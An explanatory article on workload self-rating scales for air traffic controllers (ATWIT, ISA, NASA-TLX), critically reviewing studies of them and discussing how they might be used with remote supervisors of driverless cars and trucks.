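# Workload self-ratings for air traffic controllers and their use with people who supervise robots

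## What workload ratings measure, and in which jobs

A workload self-rating is a number a person gives to report how hard they are working. Air traffic researchers collect these ratings from controllers, mostly in simulators. For example, a controller watches a radar display with about ten aircraft on it. Once a minute, the clock at the bottom of the display starts blinking, and she stops it by pressing one of ten buttons on a box in front of her. Pressing 1 or 2 means that she can do everything easily, and 9 or 10 means that she will probably have to leave some tasks undone.

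*Air Traffic Controller Workload* (Stein, 1985) described this procedure for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and called it the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT). ATWIT and Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), a British method with five buttons, are in-task probes, which are short requests to rate current workload during the work. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a post-task scale, a questionnaire filled in at the end of a period of work.

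If the controller's workload rating rose from 6 to 9, a supervisor could pass some of her aircraft to a colleague or have someone take over from her. People who oversee driverless taxis and trucks remotely also sit at workstations, and someone in their operations center has to decide when one of them has too much to do. Would the same numbered buttons help with that decision?

### Taskload, workload and performance

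Taskload is the demands of the work, such as the number of aircraft and the actions they require. Workload is the effort that a particular person feels they spend in meeting those demands, and this is what a rating measures. The two are easy to confuse. *Flight to the Future* (National Research Council, 1997) notes that various authors have used "workload" for the demands of the task, the effort, the resulting performance and the state of the person's body.

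*Investigating the Validity of Performance and Objective Workload Evaluation Research (POWER)* (Manning, Mills and colleagues, 2001) describes a controller's performance as how effectively her actions keep aircraft apart and traffic moving. The main concern is a loss of separation, in which a controller lets two aircraft come closer than the required distance. The FAA used to call this an operational error. Manning and colleagues pointed out that such errors are so rare that they reveal little about any one controller's performance. This is partly why controllers are asked how hard they are working.

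Suppose two controllers handle the same sector with the same ten aircraft, two of which will cross at the same altitude. One has worked the sector for years, sees the crossing early and resolves it with a single change of altitude. She presses 4. The other notices it late, turns both aircraft and then has to put them back on their routes, while also answering a pilot who wants to know what is going on. He presses 8. Both started with the same taskload and kept the aircraft the required distance apart, but his workload was much higher. His extra instructions also gave him more to do, which is normal in this job because a controller's actions change the traffic that the controller then has to manage.

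Stein's data show how much effort can change while traffic stays the same. His ten volunteers practised on one script of simulated traffic, in two versions that differed only in the aircraft's call signs. Over four practice runs, their average rating fell from 8.59 to 5.51. The volunteers were controllers with a median of 15 years' experience, but the sector and the keyboard were new to them. Even after the training, ratings at a given level of traffic differed considerably between controllers, and Stein advised supervisors to adjust any computed forecast of workload using what they knew of the individual.

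Performance can hold steady while workload rises, because people can try harder or change how they work. The National Research Council cites Sperandio, who found in 1971 that controllers responded to an unexpected rise in traffic by spending less time on each aircraft. Controllers also drop less important tasks, space aircraft further apart, keep new aircraft out of the sector or ask a colleague to take over a task.

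Several of these actions are forms of load-shedding, which means reducing a person's taskload by moving, delaying or refusing work. Stein's volunteers, for example, could refuse a new aircraft when they felt they had all the traffic they could handle. In relief, by contrast, another person takes over the workstation and the taskload stays the same.

An observer who looks only at results may therefore see nothing wrong until these reserves run out, even though the capacity to deal with an emergency has already shrunk. The reasoning is plausible, but the National Research Council found little direct evidence from working control rooms that errors increase in this way.

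A controller can also lose situation awareness before any aircraft get too close together. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Controllers call it "the picture", and some of Stein's volunteers lost it in the two busier kinds of simulation.

### The controller's job and the robot supervisor's

An en route controller handles aircraft between airports. The airspace is divided into sectors, and the controller at a sector's radar position accepts each aircraft from the neighboring sector, keeps it apart from the others by radioing instructions on altitude, heading and speed, and passes it on. Transferring responsibility from one sector to the next is called a handoff. The controller gets information from several sources at once, including the radar screen, the strips that show each flight's plan, the radio and the telephone lines to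 other controllers.

A robot supervisor watches over one or more largely autonomous robots, drones or vehicles and steps in when needed. The amount of watching varies by firm. Remote assistants at the robotaxi company Waymo do not monitor the cars continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They answer requests from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice. In February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one person to 43 cars if the whole fleet were out. Specialists at the driverless-truck company Aurora also answer requests from the trucks and cannot drive them, according to Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

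Some supervisors can drive the car as well as advise it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an inquiry into seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla's supervisors can take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Advice alone can also do harm. The inquiry cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote assistant had given wrong information.

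The two jobs have different rhythms, which is important when collecting ratings. An en route controller nearly always has something to do. Manning, Mills and colleagues (2002), in *Using Air Traffic Control Taskload Measures and Communication Events to Predict Subjective Workload*, counted the messages in recorded traffic from the Kansas City en route center. They found about 25 every four minutes, which filled 29% of the time, even though the instructors who watched the recordings judged the traffic to be light. The load usually builds as aircraft arrive, so a rating taken now should also give some indication of the load over the next few minutes.

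A remote assistant may wait for a request and then have to make sense of a blocked road within seconds. Supervisors whose job includes watching may spend that wait looking at screens that require no action. A workload rating prompted during a quiet period will reflect the workload of that period. It is hard for outsiders to know how long these periods last, since all seven companies declined to tell the senator's office how often their operators step in. Without that information, a ratio of one person to 43 cars could mean a light load or a heavy one.

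Controllers also have more experience in their job than remote assistants do. They hold certificates, and most of those who take part in rating studies can compare the present day with years of busy and slow ones. Remote assistance is a new occupation with no federal standards in the United States, and Aurora devises its own training. If Stein's veterans needed several hours before their ratings settled in an unfamiliar sector, a newly hired assistant's ratings will probably drift for some time too, and a drop from 8 to 6 could reflect practice rather than easier work.

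The working day is also longer. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks away from the workstation, whereas the FAA controllers' labor agreement limits operational duty without a break to two consecutive hours. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, already uses self-reports. It wrote to the senator that its remote assistants fill in a questionnaire before every shift that asks whether they are well rested and sober. The answers concern fitness to start work, so they can't show how demanding the work is later in the shift.

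### What people do with a rating

Researchers mostly use workload ratings to compare designs. Before a control center adopts a new display or procedure, the FAA wants to know whether it makes the work harder and whether it raises productivity as promised. Researchers can have controllers handle similar traffic with the old equipment and the new, then compare the average ratings.

Ratings also help with planning staff. Managers have to decide how many people a sector needs and where its boundaries should run, so they want to know the workload in advance. Stein's experiment tested a formula that estimates workload from traffic data alone, by comparing its estimates against controllers' ratings. A later model, which the National Academies reviewed, assigns a time to each of the radar controller's tasks, with different times for different kinds of handoff.

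A rating has to be more trustworthy when a supervisor acts on it during a shift than when a researcher studies it. ATWIT and ISA were developed in research on future systems, where pressing a high button had no consequences for the person who pressed it. Stein's volunteers worked under code numbers, and their instructions promised that nobody could use the data to identify them. The researcher could also average the ratings of all ten, so one controller who pressed 8 where the others pressed 5 had little effect on the result. A supervisor in a working center has only one person's 8 at one moment. That person knows that the 8 may bring someone over to the desk, and may welcome or dread this. The main question for a center that supervises robots is whether a rating is trustworthy enough to act on under these conditions.

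A midair collision in Washington shows why people would want to measure controllers' workload. On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines flight collided, and all 67 people on board the two aircraft died. One tower controller at Reagan National Airport was handling both airplanes and helicopters, work that the tower could divide between two people. Homendy (2026), chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gave Congress the board's analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Ten to fifteen minutes before the accident, the controller had about ten aircraft, half of them helicopters, and felt "a little overwhelmed". He thought of asking for a second controller, but then a helicopter left the airspace and he did not ask. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft.

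The tower had enough staff that night to divide the work. Its procedures and training documents contained no guidance on how or when a controller should ask for relief. The NTSB named the high workload of the combined positions as one of several causes, along with the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. A button box might have recorded that the controller felt "a little overwhelmed" while there was still time to bring in a second person. But the controller might not have given that feeling a high rating, and even a high rating might not have led anyone to act.

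### Too much work and too little

The supervisor in the Washington tower told investigators that the work had not needed to be divided in the hour before the accident, because there was only one helicopter at a time. He was listening to the controller on a loudspeaker and looking out of the window. He had been on duty at one position or another for over four hours, the last two or more as supervisor, and the NTSB concluded that he was probably less alert by then. The two-hour limit in the labor agreement did not apply to him. His task was to watch over work that mostly went well without him, which is closer to a robot supervisor's task than the controller's was.

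Overload is dangerous because a person who has used up every shortcut starts to leave things undone. Underload also does harm, by weakening attention. In laboratory studies of people who watch for rare events, detection gets slower and less reliable, and most of the decline comes within the first half hour, according to the National Research Council. Reviews of operational errors have also found that many occurred in light or moderate traffic. Staying alert for something that hardly ever happens takes considerable mental effort, so workload can be high even when taskload is low, and a supervisor who looked only at the number of requests would miss that effort.

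People can also give low workload ratings when their situation awareness is poor. In *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, Willems and Truitt (1999) had 16 certified controllers work simulated traffic for half an hour at a time. The controllers either managed the traffic as usual or only monitored it while the aircraft kept themselves apart, which is about as close as an air traffic simulator comes to supervising robots. They gave lower workload ratings when they monitored. The researchers also telephoned them with questions during the runs, such as which of two aircraft was higher, and used the speed of their answers to measure situation awareness. By that measure, awareness was worse under monitoring, and it fell sharply when the monitored traffic was heavy. Afterwards, the controllers judged that their awareness had been as good as when they were in control.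 Half an hour in a simulator is a short trial, and answer speed is an indirect measure. Still, a low rating from someone watching robots could mean either that little is happening or that she has lost track of what they are doing without noticing.

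## Choosing a scale: ISA, ATWIT and NASA-TLX

Choosing a workload scale means deciding what question people will answer and when. With ISA and ATWIT, people give one rating at a time while they work, and with NASA-TLX they give six when they have finished. ISA and ATWIT both use buttons, but their ratings do not convert neatly. A controller who has stopped updating her flight strips so that she can keep aircraft apart would press the second-highest of ISA's five buttons, but one of the top two of ATWIT's ten. A rule to send help at the top level would therefore get her help under ATWIT but not under ISA.

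### ISA

The UK's Air Traffic Control Evaluation Unit, at Bournemouth airport, developed ISA. French and Dutch researchers and the European agency Eurocontrol later adopted it. A guide to the method, *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)*, describes a keypad at each workstation with five colored buttons in a vertical line, and a small light in the controller's line of sight. The light flashes, usually every two minutes, and the controller presses the button that matches her workload at that moment. The light goes out when she answers. If she hasn't answered after 20 seconds, it goes out and the computer records a miss.

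Kirwan and colleagues used the following wording with air traffic controllers in 1997, according to another guide, *Instantaneous self-assessment of workload technique (ISA)*.

| Button | Heading | Description | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Excessive | Behind on tasks; losing track of the full picture | None |
| 4 | High | Non-essential tasks suffering; could not work at this level very long | Very little |
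| 3 | Comfortable busy pace | All tasks well in hand; busy but stimulating; could keep going continuously | Some |
| 2 | Relaxed | More than enough time for all tasks; active less than half the time | Ample |
| 1 | Under-utilised | Nothing to do; rather boring | Very much |

The headings vary between users. The original keypad had Overload, Fully Occupied, Moderate, Light and Low. Eurocontrol's simulation center at Brétigny preferred Very High, High, Fair, Low and Very Low, because many of the controllers who came there were not native English speakers. The bottom row is worth checking before copying the scale, because *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)* has the heading "Low (Light Work)" for both level 1 and level 2.

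People press the middle buttons most, and these are the hardest to define. A controller knows when she is behind on her tasks or has nothing to do, but having tasks "well in hand" is hard to distinguish from having "more than enough time" for them. It therefore helps to explain the scale before the first session, with an example situation for each level, and then let people practice on a small task. Otherwise, one person may press 3 and another 2 for the same workload.

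ISA has no scoring formula, so the analyst plots the ratings over time and looks for peaks. An average is less useful, partly because a simulation usually starts and ends with little traffic, which pulls the average down. The levels are also ranks, so the steps between them may not be equal. Going from 4 to 5 means falling behind, which is a bigger change than going from 2 to 3. An average of 3 could come from an hour at a comfortable pace or from an hour split between boredom and overload.

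Usually, one computer serves eight keypads and shows the person running the exercise a live chart for each workstation. An operations center would need much the same display, but so far ISA has mostly been used in simulators.

There is little evidence that ISA measures workload. In 1996 Tattersall and Foord had people follow a moving square with a joystick, and made the task harder by speeding up the square. The ISA ratings agreed with the ratings people gave after the session and with how accurately they tracked the square. This is encouraging, but following a square involves none of the planning and coordination in a controller's job. People also tracked less accurately while they were giving ISA ratings, which is a drawback of any question asked during a task.

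### ATWIT

Stein defined workload for his volunteers as "all the physical and mental effort" that the job required, including planning, communicating and keeping the picture. He then told them what the ten buttons meant:

- 1 and 2: workload is low, and the controller can do everything easily.
- 3, 4 and 5: workload is moderate, and the chance of error is low but rising.
- 6, 7 and 8: workload is relatively high, with some chance of mistakes.
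- 9 and 10: workload is very high, and the controller will probably have to leave some tasks undone.

The definition is about effort, but controllers have to choose among the six middle buttons by estimating their chance of making a mistake. An experienced controller who is working as hard as she can and is sure of her traffic could press 8 for her effort or 4 for her chance of a mistake, and the instructions do not specify which to use. A controller who has overlooked two aircraft on crossing paths has a high chance of error, but he will press a low button because he does not know it. ISA's upper levels mostly avoid this problem because they describe things that a person can check at the time, such as whether tasks are waiting.

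A center that wants warnings of error might still prefer the ATWIT wording because it refers directly to errors, but this makes the results harder to interpret. If high ratings preceded errors, this could mean that effort leads to errors, or just that controllers are fairly good at predicting their own mistakes.

Two sentences in Stein's instructions are worth copying for any scale. Stein told the controllers that admitting to working hard, or to doing very little, did not make them less professional, and encouraged them to use the whole scale.

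Stein scored a missed answer as 10 because most of the controllers told him they missed one only when completely occupied. The rule works only if people have plenty of time to answer. In the first training run, his volunteers took almost 50 seconds on average to press a button after the clock began blinking, and in the fourth they still took 26. ISA's 20-second limit would have cut off some of those answers, so a designer who combined it with Stein's rule would record slow answers as maximum workload.

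Later researchers often used seven buttons instead of ten. One argument for the change was that people would make fewer mistakes if all the questionnaires in a study had the same number of points. The seven-point versions kept a low end and a high end but dropped the descriptions, so each person had to decide what a 5 meant.

### Seven buttons or ten

Fincannon and Ahlstrom (2014), in *Scale Size of the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT)*, compared the seven-point and ten-point versions of ATWIT to find out which was better. They collected 15 studies that had compared ATWIT ratings with the number of aircraft. Ten used the ten-point scale and five used the seven-point scale. For each study they took the correlation between the two measures, a number that is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was .847 for the ten-point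 scale and .733 for the seven-point scale. The difference was statistically significant, and they recommended the ten-point scale.

Fincannon and Ahlstrom's argument depends on reliability, the extent to which ratings are free of random error. Random error weakens the correlation between ratings and the number of aircraft. If the aircraft are counted without error, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the scale's reliability. A scale with a higher correlation should therefore be more reliable, all else being equal. They suggested that controllers, as experts, mostly use the lower part of the scale, and that extra buttons there let them separate light work from moderate work.

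The gap may be too large for reliability alone to explain. The seven-point scale's reliability would have to be (.733 / .847)², or about 75%, of the ten-point scale's. That would be a large drop from removing three buttons, and some of the general research on rating scales that Fincannon and Ahlstrom cite favors seven points or even five.

The seven-point versions lacked the descriptions as well as three of the buttons, so we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered. The two groups of studies also had different raters. Four of the five seven-point studies list 16 participants. In two of these, the 2001 report by Manning and colleagues and Manning, Mills and colleagues (2002), *Using Air Traffic Control Taskload Measures and Communication Events to Predict Subjective Workload*, 16 instructors from the FAA Academy watched replays of eight traffic samples from four sectors of the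 Kansas City center. Both evidently report the same ratings from the same people.

The same five authors also wrote a 2001 conference paper on nearly the same subject as the 2002 report, and the paper probably draws on the same ratings. The fourth study with 16 participants is a 2004 report by Rantanen. It may analyze the same instructors again or a separate group.

Manning and colleagues asked the instructors to press the button for the workload they thought the controller in the recording had experienced, not their own. Since the traffic was light, the instructors' average ratings for each four-minute period ranged only from 2.01 to 3.54 out of 7. A range this narrow keeps correlations low, however many buttons the scale has. Stein, by contrast, designed his three kinds of simulation to differ widely, with averages of about 5, 9 and 10.5 aircraft.

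If the three papers by Manning and colleagues count as one study, two or three independent seven-point studies remain, with 38 or 54 people instead of 86. The average correlation changes only slightly, to about .72. But the significance test treated the five studies as separate, so its result no longer holds. The correlations in the two groups also overlap, since three of the ten-point studies had correlations of .721, .767 and .790, within the range of the seven-point studies.

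The entry for Stein's experiment is also odd. Fincannon and Ahlstrom list 12 participants and a correlation of .899, but Stein had ten controllers and reported .776 for ratings averaged over 15 minutes. The higher figure may come from his averages over longer periods, which smooth out more random variation. Using .776 instead lowers the ten-point average only slightly, to .837. But if both figures come from the same button presses, the choice of averaging period changed the correlation as much as the three extra buttons supposedly did.

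Using the number of aircraft as the standard has a more basic problem. A scale that followed it perfectly would add nothing to the count, which a computer can produce without asking anyone. Ratings are worth collecting because they can show how hard each person finds the same traffic. A scale that captured more of this might correlate less with the count. A better test would be to give the same controllers both versions, with the same descriptions, in repeated runs of similar traffic, and see which version produced steadier answers.

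The case for ten buttons over seven is therefore weak. Written descriptions are useful regardless of these correlations, because they give a supervisor some reason to think that a 5 from one person means the same as a 5 from another.

### NASA-TLX

NASA-TLX grew out of the observation that people mean different things by workload. One person may be rating how difficult the task was and another how hard he tried, and nobody can tell this from the number. Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, therefore broke the question into parts. They took ratings of ten factors from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to supervisory control and aircraft simulation, and settled on six dimensions:

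- **Mental demand:** how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required.
- **Physical demand:** how much bodily activity it required.
- **Temporal demand:** how much time pressure the person felt from the pace of the work.
- **Performance:** how successful the person thinks they were.
- **Effort:** how hard the person had to work, mentally and physically, to perform as they did.
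- **Frustration:** how insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed the person felt.

The person marks each dimension on a line divided into 20 steps, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. Five of the lines run from low to high, but the performance line runs from good to poor, so someone who thinks she did well should mark it near 0. This is easy to get wrong, so a center should point it out every time it trains someone.

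The original method also weights the ratings. For each of the 15 possible pairs of dimensions, the person picks the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. A dimension's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. To get the weighted score, the analyst multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results and divides by 15. The raw score is the average of the six ratings and doesn't require the pair comparisons.

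Suppose a controller has just finished an hour of heavy traffic and answers as follows.

| Dimension | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **290** | **15** | **970** |

Her weighted score is 970 / 15 = 64.7, and her raw score is 290 / 6 = 48.3. The weighted score is 16 points higher because she gave the most weight to the dimensions she rated highest, and none to physical demand. If a center took a limit of 60 from a study that used weighted scores and applied it to raw scores, it would conclude that her workload in this hour was acceptable.

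### Leaving out dimensions

NASA-TLX's physical demand dimension seems unnecessary for someone who sits at a screen. Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, examined whether fighter pilots could skip it and perhaps some of the other dimensions. Twenty combat-ready F/A-18 pilots filled in the questionnaire after 716 simulator missions, and the analysis used 711 of them. The researchers then calculated scores for shorter versions from the same answers and checked whether these ranked the missions in the same order as the full index.

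Physical demand had by far the lowest average rating, 13.7 out of 100. Averaging the other five dimensions gave almost the same order as averaging all six, with rank correlations of .98 for the raw score and .97 for the weighted score. With only mental demand, temporal demand and frustration, the correlations were .83 and .76. Mansikka and Virtanen recommended dropping physical demand, and using only those three dimensions when time is short.

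The correlations are less impressive than they look, because each short version is part of the index it is compared with. Even if the six ratings were unrelated but varied equally, the average of any five would correlate at about .91 with the average of all six (the square root of 5/6), and the average of any three at about .71 (the square root of 3/6). The correlations of .98 and .83 are moderately higher than these figures. The analysis also doesn't show whether the full index measures workload. Mansikka and Virtanen call for a comparison with independent evidence, such as recordings of the heart or the brain.

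Dropping physical demand still seems reasonable for desk work. It shortens the questionnaire by about a sixth, and in the fighter study it hardly changed the order of the missions. The three-dimension version is riskier. Mansikka and Virtanen cite a study of surgeons in which frustration added little, so the best three dimensions may depend on the job. They also write that mental demand and effort had the highest average ratings, but in their table frustration is highest at 54.7 and effort is well below it at 41.1. A center would be wise to keep both effort and frustration.

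Any change to the list also changes the score. The controller in the example would get a raw score of 56 without physical demand, and 60 if the list kept only mental demand, temporal demand and frustration. Scores from different versions should not go on the same chart.

### Objections to the TLX score

Hart and Staveland acknowledged the most basic objection, that no independent measure of workload exists to check a rating against and that the scale has no natural zero or unit, so 60 is not twice as much as 30. They added that comparing absolute ratings across different types of task is not generally meaningful. They replied that people who disagree about the numbers still largely agree on which tasks are harder, and to some extent on how much harder. This is enough for comparing two displays, but a supervisor can compare a single 60 only with that person's earlier scores.

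Critics can also object that the six dimensions should not be added together. The three kinds of demand are close to taskload as the person perceives it. Effort is workload in the sense used here, performance is a result, and frustration is a feeling. If the controller in the example had rated mental demand 20 points lower and frustration 20 points higher, her raw score would still be 48.3, although her hour would have been quite different. The fighter pilots' answers give this objection some support. Their ratings of mental demand, temporal demand and frustration tended to move together, as did their ratings of performance and effort, but the first set of ratings was only weakly related to the second.

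Hart and Staveland defended the combined score by arguing that people experience workload as a mixture, which varies with the task and the person. That may be true, but it is a better reason to collect six ratings than to add them up. They also meant the ratings to show where the workload came from. If a remote assistant rates temporal demand high and everything else low, slower arrivals might help. If frustration is high instead, the software may be at fault. A center that stores only the total loses this information.

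The weights also don't reflect how much a person thinks the dimensions differ in importance. Anyone who chooses consistently among the 15 pairs gets the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the top dimension always gets a third of the total and the bottom one gets nothing. Mansikka and Virtanen let pilots set the weights more freely, and at least one pilot gave mental demand 49%, which the 15 pairs cannot produce. The simplest solution is to use raw scores. In the fighter data, weighting made little difference to the order of the missions, and the average scores were fairly close, at 47.0 weighted and 43.2 raw.

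The questionnaire also relies on memory, since people fill it in afterwards. Manning and colleagues warned that people may give too much weight to events near the beginning or end of a session and may forget others altogether. Someone who was overloaded for ten minutes of an otherwise quiet hour could easily give a moderate score. Asking about a short, clearly defined period reduces the problem, as does collecting ISA or ATWIT ratings during the session to show when workload peaked.

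Finally, subjective ratings often disagree with objective measures of workload, and current theory in ergonomics does not explain why, according to Matthews (2019). One solution Matthews proposes is to set the theory aside and ask only whether a measure predicts something important in practice. This suits an operations center, which needs a useful warning more than a correct theory of workload. With this approach, the center also has to show that the scores predict something in its own work, because a good record in cockpits proves little about remote assistance.

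A rating that does not match the taskload may still be informative. Hart and Staveland pointed out that people who believe they are overloaded may shed tasks or lower their standards, even when the demands are light. A supervisor who dismissed a high score because the queue was short could miss these changes.

### Matching the scale to the purpose

Two other scales appear often in aviation studies. With SWAT, the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique, people rate their time load, mental effort and emotional stress as low, fair or high. The three ratings tend to rise together under strain, according to *Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT)*. A 1995 Eurocontrol comparison found that answering SWAT disturbed controllers more than answering ISA did. On the Bedford scale, which British researchers developed for pilots, people answer a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether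 the workload was tolerable, that lead to one of ten levels of spare capacity.

NASA-TLX scores arrive too late for decisions during a shift, which leaves ISA and ATWIT. ISA is the better starting point for robot supervisors because its descriptions concern the present state of the work, and it is the only one of the three scales with a level for having nothing to do. Its wording would need some adjustment, since someone watching screens may not know whether that counts as being "active". NASA-TLX is more useful for finding out afterwards why a shift was hard.

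| Scale | What the person rates | When | Time needed | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISA | Current workload on five levels, described by spare capacity and the state of the tasks | During work, usually every two minutes | One button press, within 20 seconds | Following workload live, including periods with too little to do |
| ATWIT, ten points | Current workload, described largely by the chance of error | During work, every minute in Stein's experiment | One button press | Detailed records of how workload rises and falls in a simulator |
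| ATWIT, seven points | Current workload from low to high, without descriptions | During work, every four minutes in the study by Manning and colleagues | One button press | Comparison with earlier seven-point studies |
| NASA-TLX, raw | Six dimensions, each from 0 to 100 | After a period of work | A minute or two | Reviewing shifts and comparing tools or procedures |
| NASA-TLX, weighted | The same six dimensions, plus 15 choices between pairs | After a period of work | A few minutes | Research that has to match earlier weighted scores |

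## Collecting ratings without disturbing the work

Rating your workload adds a little work. A center that asks every two minutes will ask each person 240 times in an eight-hour shift, so even a slight disturbance could add up. The center has to decide how often to ask, what signal to give, how people should answer, how long to wait and what to record when no answer comes. The least disruptive ways of asking also tend to miss people's busiest moments.

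### How often to ask

ISA ratings are usually collected every two minutes, while Stein used an interval of one minute and Manning and colleagues used four. Longer intervals risk missing peaks in workload, and shorter ones risk interrupting the controller's thinking, according to *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)*.

The right interval between ratings depends on how long workload peaks last. Suppose a controller is overloaded for 90 seconds, starting at a random moment, and always answers at once. Asking every minute is certain to catch the peak. Asking every two minutes catches it 75% of the time (90/120), and asking every four minutes only 38% (90/240). A longer interval also delays any warning. A center should find out how long its peaks last before it copies an interval from air traffic control.

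Another option is to ask for a rating when the work changes. *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)* describes how Airbus did this in prototype airliners. An observer on board triggered a four-key keypad on the instrument panel when the pilots' tasks changed significantly, or about every three minutes. The observer also rated the pilots' effort on a seven-point scale and noted any errors as minor, important or safety-related. This method ties each rating to a known event. But if most ratings come from busy moments, their average will overstate the workload of the whole flight.

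Notifications can disrupt people less if they arrive when workload is low, according to Bailey and Iqbal in *Understanding Changes in Mental Workload*, and theorists have suggested that such moments come at the boundaries between subtasks. A program that asked for ratings only at those boundaries might disturb people very little, but it would collect ratings only when workload is low. It is better to give the signal at fixed times and let people choose, within limits, when to answer, as ISA and ATWIT do.

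### The signal and the response

ISA uses a small light to prompt controllers for a rating. According to *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)*, controllers already face so many signals that one more makes little difference to them. For the same reason, they could easily overlook the light. Stein avoided this problem by using the clock on the radar display, where the controllers were already looking.

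A sound is harder to overlook, but in a control room it competes with radio calls and reaches people at the neighboring desks. It doesn't guarantee an answer either. In *Workload Alerts*, Maior, Wilson and Sharples (2018) used a phone sound to prompt people playing an air traffic control game. One player reported sometimes hearing it "in my subconscious" and paying no attention, because the game took all of their concentration.

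People can learn to find the buttons on a keypad by feel. A touchscreen is cheaper to add to an existing workstation, but people have to look at it to enter a rating. A single quick press should be enough on either device. Stein's controllers had to hold the button down for a second and a half before the computer recorded the rating. He had expected an upgrade to remove this requirement, but it never came.

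People can also answer aloud, which leaves their hands and eyes free. *Instantaneous self-assessment of workload technique (ISA)* describes a version in which someone asks for the rating and the controller says the number. Controllers can't do this while talking to a pilot, and some who would press 5 in private may not want to say it where colleagues can hear.

### What asking costs

The best-known evidence that ISA disturbs people comes from Tattersall and Foord's *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996), in which people followed a moving square with a joystick. The ISA ratings agreed with later ratings and with tracking accuracy. They also correlated significantly with heart rate variability (how much the time between beats varies), but not with average heart rate.

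In Tattersall and Foord's study, people did a tracking task less accurately during the 20-second periods for rating their workload, whether they spoke the rating or entered it by hand. Tattersall and Foord concluded that Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) was of limited use compared with less intrusive measures.

Their result for spoken answers conflicts with an earlier one. In 1995 David and Pledger compared ISA with the more disruptive SWAT in Report 275 of the Eurocontrol Experimental Centre, using the air traffic control simulation TRACON/PRO. People gave ratings by voice or keyboard and controlled the traffic by voice or keyboard. According to *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)*, performance fell slightly when people entered ISA ratings on a keyboard but not when they spoke them.

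Keyboard ratings seemed to do as much harm whether or not people controlled traffic by keyboard, so competition between the rating and the work for the same hands probably doesn't explain the harm. Perhaps people had to look away from the traffic to find the right key. In the tracking task, even spoken ratings did harm, which suggests that choosing a number also takes some attention.

Tracking is an unusually sensitive test of distraction. The square never stops moving, so a person who thinks about something else for a second falls behind. A controller's work has gaps, and after she tells a pilot to climb, she can press a button while the aircraft gains altitude. When she is very busy, she can leave the light flashing until she finishes the urgent work. Tattersall and Foord's participants had no such gaps, so their loss of accuracy probably overstates what a controller would lose.

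The tracking task could also understate the harm of interrupting a controller's plans. A person returning to the joystick can see at once where the square is, but a controller returning to her traffic has to remember what she was about to do and may forget an instruction she had planned for an aircraft. The effect might not appear until minutes later, and researchers would have trouble linking it to the button press.

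Interruption research in general has the same weakness. Zijlstra (1999) found hardly any research on interruptions in real work. Cellier and Eyrolle (1992) found that interruptions made people slower and more prone to error, but Zijlstra pointed out that they used typical laboratory tasks. One exception was Kirmeyer's 1988 study of police radio dispatchers, whose job resembles a controller's. Kirmeyer found that coping with simultaneous, competing demands led to higher workload.

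Stein's controllers disagreed about how much the rating task bothered them. At the end of the week, nine of the ten rated, from 1 to 10, how much each of 25 features of the simulation had added to their workload. Ratings for answering the workload prompts varied widely, with a median of 6 and an average of 6.1. Giving handoffs averaged 6.4, and conflicts between aircraft averaged 5.3. That is high for a task meant to measure workload without adding much to it. Stein attributed part of the added workload to the button that controllers had to hold down, and was surprised that the median wasn't higher. In interviews, the controllers said that answering became easier with practice.

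Stein concluded that the controllers could give ratings without noticeable loss of performance. But they gave ratings in every run, so there were no runs without the button box for comparison. Jordan, who helped develop ISA, also concluded in 1994 that it was not intrusive.

Maior and colleagues compared runs with and without self-ratings and found mixed results. Their 32 participants learned a game in which they landed and launched as many aircraft as possible without accidents. Each person played four seven-minute runs, and in two of them rated their workload on the five-point ISA scale every 30 seconds. In two of the runs, desk lamps also changed color when a brain sensor detected high workload. The researchers reversed the lamp colors partway through the study, which created two groups.

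In the first group, people landed significantly fewer aircraft when they had to give ratings. In the second group, the ratings had no overall effect, and people did worst in the runs with neither ratings nor lamps. With both groups combined, performance did not differ significantly between the four kinds of run. Maior and colleagues nevertheless concluded that ISA harmed performance. Their evidence for this is weak because the effect appeared in only one group, especially since they asked for ratings four times as often as ISA users normally do.

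The players disagreed as much as Stein's controllers had. Twelve thought giving ratings had made them perform worse, and fifteen thought it had made no difference. One said answering took less than a second. Another said it "takes you out of the action" and that they then needed a while to work out where they had been.

Asking for ratings probably disturbs a practiced controller's work little, provided that she can answer with one press and can delay her answer. However, none of these studies measured the disturbance in a working control room. A center could measure it by having the same people do similar work with and without the prompts and comparing their speed and accuracy. They would need to practice with the button box first, so that its unfamiliarity doesn't add to the measured disturbance.

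### Late and missed answers

People who are very busy put off answering the prompts, then stop answering. One player in Maior and colleagues' study forgot about the ratings as the game got harder and remembered them only when relaxed. The prompts work partly as a secondary task, which people neglect when the main task takes all their capacity, so a late or missing answer can itself be a sign of high workload.

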